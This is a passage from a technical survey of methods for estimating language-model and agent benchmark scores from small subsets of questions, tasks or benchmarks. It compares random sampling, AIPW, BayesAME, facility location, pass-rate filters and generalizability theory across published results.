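Suppose a model answers 60% of a 10% sample correctly, and the predictions average 58% for the sample and 52% for the other questions. The sample was apparently too easy, so the estimate falls to 60 − 0.9 × 6 = 54.6%. If the reference models don't help predict the new model's answers, the two predicted averages will be about equal and the estimate will stay close to the plain average on the sample.

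Bowyer and colleagues took the reference models from the weaker half of the leaderboard and compared the methods on the top 30%.

| Questions and scoring | Error, similar models | Error, stronger models | Kendall's τ, stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR, regression with pairs | 1.93 | 11.36 | 0.51 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, regression with pairs | 2.31 | 11.18 | 0.60 |
| Method of Maia Polo and colleagues | 2.35 | 4.28 | 0.73 |
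| Random, AIPW | 3.02 | 3.57 | 0.77 |
| Random, plain average | 3.54 | 3.82 | 0.76 |

The method that worked best for models similar to those it was fitted on was among the worst for stronger models. It used ridge regression to predict full scores from answers to the chosen questions, which pulls estimates towards the average score of the models used for fitting, and those models all had lower scores. If it moves each estimate a fifth of the way towards an average of 40%, its estimate is one point too low for a model with a true score of 45% and eight points too low for a model with a true score of 80%. A strong model may also answer all the chosen questions correctly, in which case the subset can't show how much better it is than another strong model.

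Models from a new developer increased the error much less. When Bowyer and colleagues left a whole family of models out of the reference set, mRMR's error rose only from 1.90 to 1.92 points on six benchmarks. So it matters more that the reference models cover the new model's level of performance than that they include its family.

AIPW was slightly better than the plain average for both groups of models, but Zhang and colleagues call such gains modest. They conclude that prediction from few questions fails for frontier models, where evaluators need it most. Any model that sets a new record by definition scores above all its reference models.

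### Selection with the same scoring

Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026) reply in *BayesAME* that selection does help, even for stronger models, if the reference scores distinguish the questions well enough. Their method groups questions with identical reference scores and estimates the new model's ability on each group. It initially assumes that the model will do similarly on groups with similar reference scores, so an answer in one group also changes the estimates for related groups.

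BayesAME then selects the question that should most reduce the uncertainty in its estimate of the full score. It stops when the estimate has stabilized and its 95% interval is narrow enough. Like AIPW, it uses the new model's answers to determine which reference patterns matter.

This rule works poorly if many questions have the same pattern. Ten reference models with right-or-wrong scores can produce only 1,024 patterns, so the roughly 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro would average at least 11 per pattern. BayesAME cannot distinguish between questions with the same pattern, although some may be much harder than others for the new model. It therefore chooses questions at random when too many share patterns.

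Cordero Encinar and colleagues tested the method on seven benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks). On each benchmark they evaluated either ten random models or the ten best, in the latter case removing the next 20% to leave a gap. The table shows results with half of the available reference models. Its error measure adds up the root mean squared errors for all subset sizes, with more weight on larger subsets, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

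| Benchmark and scores | Models tested | Selected questions, BayesAME scoring | Random questions, BayesAME scoring | Random questions, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, right or wrong | similar | 61.5 | 66.4 | 76.5 |
| GPQA, right or wrong | stronger | 68.9 | 72.7 | 81.7 |
| BBH, right or wrong | similar | 31.7 | 36.4 | 50.4 |
| BBH, right or wrong | stronger | 38.4 | 42.0 | 52.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, right or wrong | similar | 30.2 | 30.2 | 40.2 |
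| MMLU-Pro, right or wrong | stronger | 37.2 | 37.2 | 44.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, probabilities | similar | 13.1 | 17.1 | 27.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, probabilities | stronger | 26.8 | 31.1 | 40.8 |

The third and fourth columns differ only in how the method chose the questions. Selection reduced the error by 5 to 23%, except for right-or-wrong scores on MMLU-Pro, where the method fell back on random choice. In the rows where selection made a difference, better scoring of random questions accounted for about 70% of the total improvement over the plain average.

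Cordero Encinar and colleagues present their results as overturning the scepticism about selection. The results show that selection can help beyond the range of the reference models, but they also support Zhang and colleagues' point that a random sample with good scoring is hard to beat by much. They confirm, too, that learning the scoring rule from weaker models is risky. On GPQA, scoring a random sample with a regression learned from weaker models gave an error measure of 403 for stronger models, compared with 82 for the plain average.

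### Similar questions without reference models

Evaluators can avoid reference models altogether by choosing questions from their text. The greedy method that Yao and colleagues used on their 35 benchmarks can work this way. It maximises the facility location function, named after the problem of placing warehouses near customers:

f(A) = Σᵢ max wᵢⱼ over all j in A

A is the chosen subset and wᵢⱼ is the similarity between questions i and j. The function adds up each question's similarity to the most similar chosen question, over the full collection, so another question from a well-covered area adds little. The function is monotone and submodular, so the greedy method's 63% guarantee applies. Yao and colleagues computed the similarities from the questions together with their answers or grading tests, and set the similarity between questions from different benchmarks to zero.

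The table gives the average error as a percentage of each model's score, for the overall score and for five capabilities, including coding and mathematics. All subsets were scored by plain averages within benchmarks.

| Selection | Overall, 80 questions | Overall, 200 questions | By capability, 80 questions | By capability, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 5.0% | 5.3% | 14.1% | 11.3% |
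| Random | 8.4% | 7.9% | 21.3% | 17.4% |
| Highest correlation with total score | 40.0% | 37.1% | 48.6% | 46.9% |
| Hardest questions | 69.3% | 67.8% | 69.2% | 68.4% |

Facility location's error was about a third to two fifths lower than the random sample's. The two rankings in the bottom rows did badly because many of their questions came from the same benchmark. Using plain averages also hurt them, since a model's accuracy on the hardest questions is bound to be lower than its accuracy on all questions. A regression could correct for this difference.

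Part of facility location's advantage may come from spreading the questions over more benchmarks. In a simple random sample of 80 from about 61,500 questions, a benchmark with 30 questions has only a 4% chance of being represented, yet it counts as much towards the overall score as one with 12,000. A random sample with a quota for each benchmark would be a stricter comparison. Facility location still beat random selection when Yao and colleagues allowed similarities between benchmarks, so separating the benchmarks doesn't explain all of its advantage.

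Other methods compare questions by more than their wording. *Scales++* (2025) describes questions by the cognitive demands they make, because future models may not fail on the same questions as their predecessors. *CoT-Core* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write out its reasoning for every question. The method then clusters the questions by this text and takes the most central one from each cluster.

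### Subset size, type of score and range of models

Pan and colleagues found that the benefit of selection can shrink quickly as the subset grows. They scored each subset by a simple average, or by a weighted average if the selection method supplied weights. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points. The response model used 25 reference models.

| Benchmark | Selection | 1% of questions | 5% | 10% | 20% |
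|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | random | 3.30 | 1.49 | 1.02 | 0.63 |
| MMLU | clusters by reasoning | 3.24 | 1.18 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| MMLU | response model | 2.53 | 1.12 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| MMLU-Pro | random | 3.11 | 1.32 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | clusters by reasoning | 2.96 | 1.24 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| MMLU-Pro | response model | 3.79 | 1.51 | 1.11 | 0.73 |

On MMLU, the response model's advantage over random selection fell from 0.77 points to 0.07 as the subset grew from 1% to 20%. On MMLU-Pro, the response model did worse than random selection at every size, which may reflect unstable item parameters. The greedy rule that always adds the question farthest from those already chosen did worse than random selection on both benchmarks, probably because it favours unusual questions.

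The number of questions in a subset matters more than the percentage of the benchmark it covers. A tenth of MMLU is 1,400 questions, and a random sample that large has little error for selection to remove. Pan and colleagues used a version of GPQA for which a tenth is about 20 questions. At that size, the error was 8.0 points for random selection and 7.2 for the response model, so even the better subset was too imprecise for most purposes.

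The studies' results differ most clearly for continuous scores. BayesAME gained more from selection when it used the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, because these scores are rarely identical and so distinguish the questions better. But Bowyer and colleagues found no consistent advantage for mRMR over the best random subset when the scores measured summary quality. mRMR must estimate mutual information from a few dozen scores, which is difficult for continuous data, while BayesAME only needs the distances between scores. The benefit seems to depend on the kind of score and the algorithm, not just on whether scores are continuous. Outside evaluators often lack access to a commercial model's probabilities, and an average probability is not the same as accuracy.

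BayesAME's selection was more effective with more reference models, but collecting complete answers from many models is expensive. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) describes how to use incomplete collections, in which different models have answered different questions.

An evaluator who uses a selected subset can add a random sample to check whether a new model is outside the range of the reference models. For a model that answers half the questions correctly, 200 random questions give a standard error of 3.5 points. If the regression underestimated the score by 11 points, as it typically did for the strongest models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the two estimates would probably differ enough to reveal the problem. The evaluator could then discard the regression and report the random sample's average, corrected with AIPW.

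## Agent benchmarks cut to fewer tasks

If a random sample of questions gives too imprecise an estimate, an evaluator can usually add a few hundred more. This is harder with agent tasks, because each one is a long run in which a model calls tools, reads the results and tries again. On the very long tasks of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), models averaged 94 minutes and about $48 per task. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software repair tasks, costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive model it lists.

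These costs also keep calibration data scarce. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public collection of standardised agent evaluations, cost about $40,000 to set up, yet most of its benchmarks have results for fewer than 40 agents (each a model together with its scaffold). A method for choosing tasks therefore has to work with few test takers and keep working when new scaffolds appear.

### A filter on pass rates

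*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes running new agents only on the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, a rule that needs no optimisation. The paper justifies the rule with the Rasch model, in which an item's information is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of solving the item.

| Pass rate | p(1 − p) | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 100% |
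| 30% or 70% | 0.210 | 84% |
| 15% or 85% | 0.128 | 51% |
| 5% or 95% | 0.048 | 19% |

The filter is a crude information rule. It drops a task with a 29% pass rate, which has 82% of the maximum information, but keeps one at 31%. It also ignores discrimination and, like separability in SSP-Bench, averages pass rates over agents of different abilities. Ndzomga chose the band in advance to cut benchmarks roughly in half. In a later check on seven benchmarks, a band from 10% to 90% gave rankings closer to those from the full benchmarks, with a Spearman's ρ of 0.98 instead of 0.95, but removed only about 30% of the tasks instead of 60%.

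Selecting tasks by pass rate, like selecting them under the Rasch model, can't favour overestimated discriminations because it doesn't estimate discrimination, but the pass rates are also estimates. Ndzomga considers five to ten agents enough for a first version. With five agents, only tasks that two or three of them solved fall inside the band, so a task with a true pass rate of 50% falls outside it 38% of the time, compared with 9% for 13 agents.

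### The filter against greedy regression

Ndzomga compared the filter with greedy selection, which starts with no tasks and repeatedly adds the one that most improves a ridge regression's predictions of full-benchmark scores for agents left out of the fit. The comparison also included random tasks, the easiest tasks, the hardest tasks and a sample stratified by difficulty. Every method selected the same number of tasks as the filter.

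The agents used to test a subset never took part in choosing it. Ndzomga left them out in five ways:

- one agent at a time
- one agent at a time, among agents with the same scaffold
- a random fifth of the agents
- all agents with a given scaffold
- each new agent in order of submission, with only earlier agents available for choosing tasks

The table gives the average ρ between the rankings on the subset and on all tasks. The third column shows how strongly, on average, results on two tasks correlate across agents.

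| Benchmark | Agents | Correlation between tasks | Tasks kept | Filter | Greedy | Random, average | Random, worst draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 101 | 0.30 | 39 of 89 | 0.980 | 0.988 | 0.980 | 0.962 |
| SWE-bench Verified, short version | 28 | 0.29 | 20 of 50 | 0.920 | 0.881 | 0.903 | 0.695 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 13 | 0.17 | 81 of 307 | 0.938 | 0.886 | 0.924 | 0.700 |
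| GAIA (general assistance) | 32 | 0.15 | 77 of 165 | 0.946 | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.872 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 24 | 0.12 | 4 of 65 | 0.736 | 0.753 | 0.364 | −0.189 |
| CoreBench Hard (reproducing research) | 38 | 0.10 | 14 of 45 | 0.901 | 0.869 | 0.780 | 0.588 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 26 | 0.08 | 27 of 50 | 0.944 | 0.834 | 0.860 | 0.708 |
| Online Mind2Web (web tasks) | 22 | 0.03 | 86 of 300 | 0.921 | 0.612 | 0.808 | 0.543 |

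SciCode is so hard that only four of its tasks fall in the band, and Ndzomga advises against using the filter there. On the first four benchmarks in the table, the filter beat the average random sample by less than 0.02. It clearly helped only on the last three, where the ranking of agents varies most from task to task. When agents rank similarly on most tasks, almost any sample of tasks will reproduce that ranking.

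Greedy selection won narrowly on Terminal-Bench, which has 101 agents, and failed badly on Online Mind2Web, which has 22 agents and 300 tasks. With so few agents on Online Mind2Web, greedy selection probably picked tasks that matched the full scores by luck. Ndzomga also objects to random sampling because an evaluator draws only one sample, which may be a bad one. The concern is fair, but the last column shows the single worst result from hundreds of draws.

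The easiest tasks came second overall, mainly because most of these benchmarks are hard and their easiest tasks are of medium difficulty. The easiest tasks did much worse on USACO, at 0.861, where only 14% of them were also in the filter's selection. The hardest tasks averaged 0.638 across all benchmarks, because agents that fail every task get the same score.

All of these correlations overstate how well the short versions match the full benchmark, because the full score includes the selected tasks. If a benchmark had two halves with uncorrelated scores of equal variance, each half would still correlate at 0.71 with the total. Most HAL agents also ran each task only once, so the same lucky runs raise both the short and full scores. The filter has some further advantage because the tasks it selects, those of medium difficulty, produce most of the variation in the full score.

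### Rankings, scores and stronger agents

Ndzomga's main finding is that agents' rankings can be predicted more reliably than their scores. R² measures how accurately the ridge regression predicts scores. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average score. With the best method for each benchmark, ρ was 0.95 and R² was 0.90 when one agent was left out at a time. When a whole scaffold was left out, ρ fell only to 0.92, but R² fell to 0.65.

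The rankings may have stayed stable while the score predictions got worse because a change that raises all scores by the same amount makes the predictions wrong but doesn't affect the order. But if only some agents use a new scaffold, they can move past others, so the stability seen on these leaderboards is not a general rule. The lowest R², 0.54, came from leaving out a random fifth of the agents. A shift between populations can't explain that result, because the test agents came from the same population as the rest. On the HAL benchmarks a fifth is only three to eight agents, and if their true scores are close together, even small errors give a low R².

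The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Ndzomga estimates the money saved by assuming that all tasks in a benchmark cost the same, but agents often spend the most on tasks they fail. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, GPT-6 Astra averaged $664 per unsolved task and $101 per solved one. Dropping hard tasks may therefore cut the cost by a larger share than it cuts the number of tasks. It also makes an agent look cheaper to run than it is, which matters to the buyers in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), who need an accurate agent below a cost limit.

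Hard tasks will also be the ones that distinguish the next generation of agents. Under the Rasch model, a task that today's typical agent passes 12% of the time has the maximum information, 0.25, for an agent two units stronger. A task that the typical agent passes half the time has only 0.105 for that stronger agent, but the filter keeps this task and drops the harder one. Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark occasionally and making a new selection if ρ falls below 0.75. Since unrelated halves already give about 0.7, this threshold would give a late warning. A steady rise in pass rates on the selected tasks would be an earlier sign.

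### Subsets that resemble the whole benchmark

An evaluator who wants the score as well as the ranking needs easy and hard tasks in the right proportions. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) tested this on successive configurations of one company's agent, using a benchmark of about 520 tasks. Stratifying by difficulty gave the smallest errors at most subset sizes. With subsets of 200 or more tasks, two clustering methods did worse than random sampling, possibly because versions of a single agent produce too few distinct patterns of success and failure to cluster tasks reliably.

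Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, found a similar effect with an item-response method on four versions of SWE-bench. They selected 10% of the tasks, taking either the most informative overall or the most informative within each band of difficulty. The average error in the score was 17.6 percentage points with overall selection and 4.1 with selection within bands. Kendall's τ differed much less, at 0.83 and 0.89 respectively.

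Their method also beat seven other item-response methods, whose average errors ranged from 12.6 to 28.7 points, but they did not compare it with a random sample. On the full SWE-bench, where 10% is 229 tasks, the usual formula for sampling error gives the mean score on that many random tasks an average error of at most 2.5 points, while their method's average error was 4.8. On SWE-bench Verified, where 10% is only 50 tasks, the random sample's average error would be at most 5.4 points, and their method's was 4.3.

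Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, did include random samples. They shortened benchmarks for computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Each task gets a list of numbers: every agent's partial credit on it, and whether that agent completed it. Two tasks are close together if the agents did similarly on both. The method then looks for the subset with the smallest energy distance from the full benchmark, which is

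2 × (average distance from a selected task to any task) − (average distance between selected tasks) − (average distance between all tasks)

Suppose every agent passes eight of ten tasks and fails the other two, and the distance between a passed and a failed task is 1. A subset of four passed tasks and one failed task has an energy distance of 2 × 0.32 − 0.32 − 0.32 = 0, because its proportions match the benchmark's. A subset of five passed tasks has an energy distance of 2 × 0.2 − 0 − 0.32 = 0.08. The search starts with 100 different subsets and improves each by swapping one task at a time, similar to the replacement phase of the old ETS method. An agent's estimated score is its plain average on the selected tasks.

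The researchers compared four methods of selecting 32 of 295 OSWorld tasks. They left out each of the nine agents in turn, so every selection used the results of the other eight.

| Method | How it works | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy distance | matches the full benchmark's mix of result patterns | 4.42 |
| Stratified random | draws tasks at random across levels of difficulty | 5.08 |
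| Uniform random | draws tasks at random | 5.95 |
| Item-response method | fits one ability per agent and predicts the full score from the selected tasks | 8.08 |

The item-response method did worse than drawing tasks at random. With eight agents, the standard error of a Rasch difficulty estimate is at least 0.71. The comparison does not show how much of the error came from the choice of tasks and how much from the prediction.

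The 0.66-point gap between energy distance and stratified sampling is less certain. Aggarwal and colleagues chose 50 tasks for the final benchmark, where the error in partial-credit scores was 2.16 points, compared with 4.36 at 49 tasks and 4.21 at 51. Because adding or removing one task roughly doubles the error, the low figure at 50 depends heavily on luck, and someone using the 50-task version should expect an error of about four points rather than two.

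They also had a coding agent search for better methods, using six models' results on another benchmark, OSWorld2. Over 34 attempts, the error on those six models fell from 2.43 points to 0.01. On a seventh model that the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

### When more tasks do not help

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) used HAL's data on 54 models and 13 scaffolds to study how many tasks a leaderboard needs. They drew the same number of random tasks from each of nine benchmarks, ranked the models by their average score across the benchmarks, and repeated this 500 times.

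| Tasks per benchmark | ρ with the full ranking | Same model in first place | Average change in rank | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 | 64% | 7.2 places | 94% |
| 15 | 0.93 | 83% | 4.1 places | 82% |
| 30 | 0.98 | 99% | 2.4 places | 63% |

Fifteen random tasks per benchmark give a rough ranking but don't reliably separate adjacent entries. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar result for a 40-task version of its benchmark, with five tasks from each of eight dimensions. With 24 entries on the leaderboard, choosing the tasks carefully reduced the error in the score but hardly improved the ranking. At least 95% of the entries passed each of 28 tasks in the full benchmark, and 26 of those tasks concern resisting unsafe pressure or reporting misconduct. The paper lists the 28 tasks as candidates for replacement, but some may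 belong in a quota of must-pass items.

A short version that reproduces the full ranking also reproduces its faults. Hardy and colleagues estimated how far the full ranking itself can be trusted, using generalizability theory, which splits the variation in scores by source. For a ranking of models on one benchmark, with t tasks and s scaffolds, the reliability is

V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(rest)/(ts)]

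Here V is a variance, and V(model × scaffold) measures how much the gain from a particular scaffold varies between models. Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms in the brackets but not the third. Suppose the first three variances are all 1 and the last is 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is 0.64, and infinitely many tasks would raise it only to 0.67. Running 25 tasks with four scaffolds takes the same number of runs and gives 0.76.

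On the real benchmarks, the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. Unlimited tasks would raise it by at most 0.10, and on Online Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are rough, since most of the benchmarks have only two scaffolds. Rankings of complete agents were much more reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99, because the scaffold's effect is then part of what the evaluator wants to measure. Ndzomga's short benchmarks rank complete agents, so their results do not show which underlying model is better.

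For ranking models across many kinds of work, spreading the tasks over several benchmarks helps more than adding tasks to one. Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of 0.44 when all the tasks come from a single benchmark and 0.75 when the same number of tasks is spread over all nine.

Scaffolds also complicate calibration, because leaderboards rarely test the same combinations of model and scaffold. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by treating an agent's ability in the Rasch model as the sum of its model's ability and its scaffold's ability. Results from different leaderboards can then be pooled to estimate these abilities, and the estimates can predict how a model will perform in a scaffold it hasn't been tested with, provided both have been tested in other combinations. The sum assumes that a scaffold helps every model equally. Hardy and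 colleagues' results suggest that this is a reasonable approximation on CoreBench Hard, where models rank similarly across scaffolds, but a poor one on Online Mind2Web.

### Reading the runs as well as the scores

The trace of an agent's run records its commands, edits and errors, nearly all of which is lost when the run is scored only as a pass or fail. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) uses traces stored from earlier evaluations to help predict a new agent's score. For each task, a language model lists six things to look for, such as how the agent located the faulty code. It then summarises every run under these headings, and a text encoder turns the summaries into numbers. These numbers place agents with similar runs close together, and a regression predicts a new agent's score from its position among the earlier ones. The final estimate is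 a weighted average of this prediction and one from a two-parameter response model.

The table gives the average error in percentage points when the earlier agents exclude all those from the new agent's model family.

| Benchmark | Tasks run | Random, scores only | Random, scores and traces | Adaptive, scores only | Adaptive, scores and traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
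| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 8.8 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1 | 13.7 | 12.2 | 11.2 | 9.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5 | 9.7 | 9.0 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 20 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

On SWE-bench Verified, reading the traces of random tasks helped about as much as choosing the tasks adaptively. Doing both helped more with up to five tasks, but by 20 tasks the traces added little. On Terminal-Bench, adaptive selection helped more than traces at every number of tasks. With one task per agent, traces raised the share of correct decisions about which of two agents was better from 79% to 88% on SWE-bench. On Terminal-Bench, scores alone worked best for this comparison, however many tasks were used.

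The response model did well here, unlike in *cua-speedrun*. With 20 random SWE-bench tasks, its error was 4.8 points, compared with 8.2 for the plain average. It had up to 107 earlier agents to learn from instead of eight. When Johnson and Helm cut the number of earlier agents to 20, the response model was more accurate at 20 tasks on its own than when combined with the traces.

Their cost estimates leave out the language model that summarises the runs, because they assume it costs almost nothing compared with the runs themselves. One provider banned their account because summarising so many traces looked like an attempt to copy its model's reasoning, so they tested the method with only one summarising model.

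## Choosing whole benchmarks for an evaluation suite

Spreading tasks over several benchmarks makes a ranking of models more reliable, but the evaluator must still choose which ones to include. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) count 40 or more benchmarks in a single model announcement, and many of the results are nearly redundant. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola treats each whole benchmark as an item. The evaluator runs a new model on a few selected benchmarks and predicts its scores on the others.

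### A score matrix with few dimensions

Smola assembled 11 score matrices from public results. The largest contains the accuracies of 5,452 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, with each subject counted as a benchmark. Its two leading principal components (the weighted sums of columns that capture the most variation) account for 90% of the variance, compared with the roughly 4% expected if the subjects measured 57 unrelated things. It takes six components to reach 90% for MTEB, a set of 56 tasks for models that turn text into numbers, and eight for a matrix of 114 benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards.

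Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a similar pattern in the scores of 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks. Their first factor orders the models by general capability. The second separates coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web search.

The prediction is a linear regression on scores standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on each benchmark. If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.9, a model 2 standard deviations above average on the first should be about 1.8 above average on the second, and the first explains 0.9², or 81%, of the variance in the second. With several selected benchmarks, the regression also accounts for their correlations with one another. The procedure therefore needs only the means, standard deviations and correlation matrix, which an analyst can estimate even when many scores are missing. More flexible predictors did not do significantly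 better.

The measure of success is again R², here the share of the variance in the unselected scores that the predictions explain.

### Four objectives

Let vⱼ be the share of benchmark j's variance that a regression on the selected benchmarks leaves unexplained. Explained variance is the sum

Σ (1 − vⱼ) over all benchmarks

Each selected benchmark fully explains its own variance, which adds 1 to the total explained variance. If k of N benchmarks are selected and the correlations are exact, R² for the other N − k benchmarks is therefore (explained variance − k)/(N − k). For a given k, the selection with the most explained variance also has the highest R².

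Greedy selection by explained variance has no fixed guarantee, because the objective is not submodular. Suppose one benchmark measures reading, a second has word problems that depend equally on reading and arithmetic, and three others measure mostly arithmetic. On its own, the reading benchmark explains all of its own variance and half that of the word problems, for a total of 1.5. If the word problems have already been selected, adding the reading benchmark allows the regression to subtract the reading part of their scores and predict arithmetic from the remainder. If arithmetic accounts for 90% of the variance in the other three benchmarks, the gain is then 1.85.

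Yao and colleagues also used facility location, their objective for choosing questions, to choose whole benchmarks. The similarity rᵢⱼ of benchmarks i and j is the correlation between their scores, with negative values set to zero. Each benchmark contributes only its similarity to its proxy, the selected benchmark most similar to it. The 63% guarantee still applies, and a selection is easy to check because each benchmark's proxy can be identified.

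The other two objectives come from the problem of placing sensors, such as thermometers in a building. Entropy measures how uncertain the selected scores are jointly, and greedy selection adds the benchmark with the largest vⱼ, the one that the current selection predicts worst. Mutual information measures how much the selected scores reveal about the unselected ones. The gain from adding benchmark j is

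½ log(vⱼ / uⱼ)

where uⱼ is the share of its variance that the remaining unselected benchmarks leave unexplained. The gain is large if the selected benchmarks predict j badly and the remaining ones predict it well.

### Three chemistry tests, an average and an outlier

Smola compares the objectives on a suite of seven benchmarks. Three are chemistry tests that nearly duplicate one another, and two others are only weakly related to chemistry. The sixth is the average of those two with a little noise added, and the seventh is an outlier unrelated to the rest. Suppose the chemistry tests correlate at 0.95 with one another, and the two weakly related benchmarks, law and history, correlate at 0.2 with chemistry and not at all with each other. The noisy average then correlates at 0.70 with both law and history and at 0.28 with chemistry.

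| Objective | First pick | Second pick | Third pick | R² after one | R² after two | R² after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | chemistry | average | outlier | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Facility location | chemistry | average | outlier | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Entropy | chemistry | outlier | law | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Mutual information | average | chemistry | second chemistry test | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

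Explained variance and facility location both start with a chemistry test because it is an excellent proxy for two other benchmarks. The average comes next because it is a fair proxy for both law and history. Both methods add the outlier only when the other benchmarks have proxies.

All benchmarks tie at the first step under the entropy criterion, because standardised benchmarks have the same variance. Smola breaks such ties by explained variance, so a chemistry test is chosen first. The outlier is chosen second, because chemistry leaves 100% of the outlier's variance unexplained, compared with 96% for law and 92% for the average. But running the outlier does not help predict any other benchmark.

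Selection by mutual information starts with the average because law and history together leave only 2% of its variance unexplained, but being easy to predict does not make the average a good predictor. The third pick, a second chemistry test, is nearly tied with the alternatives. The selected benchmarks and the remaining ones each leave about 10% of its variance unexplained, so its gain is barely above zero, while the gain is exactly zero for the outlier and negative for law. Adding this test lowers the R² from 0.56 to 0.48 because it was one of the few well-predicted benchmarks, and running it removes it from the list of targets.

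### The comparison on 11 matrices

For each matrix, Smola divided the models into ten groups, held out one group at a time and selected benchmarks using the other nine, then repeated this with four more random divisions. The table gives the average R² for six of the matrices with five benchmarks selected.

| Score matrix | Benchmarks | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Entropy | Random |
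|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57 | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 2 | 42 | 0.736 | 0.738 | 0.680 | 0.649 | 0.643 |
| MTEB | 56 | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| Nine pooled leaderboards | 114 | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| Epoch AI's benchmark data | 61 | 0.475 | 0.458 | 0.183 | 0.426 | 0.306 |
| BenchPress (scores from model reports) | 49 | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.059 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

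Across all 11 matrices and three suite sizes, facility location was never significantly worse than mutual information, entropy or random choice, and it was significantly better than each in about half of the 32 comparisons. Explained variance was significantly better than facility location in six, by at most 0.005. The 32 comparisons are not independent because several matrices share benchmarks.

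Random choice did well on MMLU because almost any five subjects capture the two main dimensions. Careful selection reduced the typical prediction error there from 33% to 28% of the standard deviation between models. Careful selection matters more for very small suites. On MTEB, facility location beat random choice by 0.157 with one benchmark but by only 0.023 with five, and the latter difference was not significant.

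Facility location picked the same five MMLU subjects in all 50 trials. Professional psychology was the best proxy for 27 other subjects, a miscellaneous category for 21 and elementary mathematics for 4. The last two, college mathematics and abstract algebra, were not the best proxy for any other subject, but the method chose them because the first three predicted them poorly.

On the pooled leaderboards, mutual information nearly always picked the overall score of Arena-Hard-Auto first. The other benchmarks jointly explained 95% of the variance in this score, which comes from a chat benchmark graded by a language model, but the score alone predicted them with an R² of only 0.17. Astronomy, the usual first pick of explained variance, reached 0.53. Smola also simulated leaked test questions by raising the scores of 30% of the models on one MTEB task. Entropy included that task in its first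 five picks in 90% of trials, because the distorted scores were harder to predict, while facility location and explained variance never did.

How an algorithm breaks ties can distort such comparisons. An earlier version of Smola's paper recommended mutual information because it beat entropy in small suites, but rounding errors had determined entropy's first pick. With one MMLU subject, Yao and colleagues reported an R² of about 0.61 for entropy and 0.86 for facility location, but both reach 0.86 under Smola's rule for ties. Entropy still does worse with five and ten subjects, though on MMLU the gap is under 0.01.

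Optimising on uncertain estimates can select poor benchmarks, as it did on BenchPress, which has only a third of the possible scores for its 83 models. The five benchmarks that explained the most variance according to the estimated correlations had an expected R² of 0.76, but their real R² was −0.085, worse than predicting the average for every model. On MMLU, the expected R² was 0.921 and the real R² was 0.920. Selection also got worse when Smola estimated the correlations from only about a dozen models in the pooled leaderboards. Facility location's R² fell from 0.61 to 0.14, the same as for random choice.

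### Models released after the selection

An evaluator chooses a suite for models that do not exist yet, but random trials mix old and new models. Smola therefore also selected five benchmarks using older models and tested the selection on newer models.

| Data | Older models | Later models | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Lite | 30 | 61 | 0.718 | 0.581 | 0.509 | 0.382 |
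| MTEB | 263 | 57 | 0.734 | 0.727 | 0.457 | 0.647 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 2 | 2,593 | 1,888 | 0.736 | 0.723 | 0.706 | 0.655 |
| Epoch AI | 119 | 158 | 0.635 | 0.682 | 0.627 | 0.511 |

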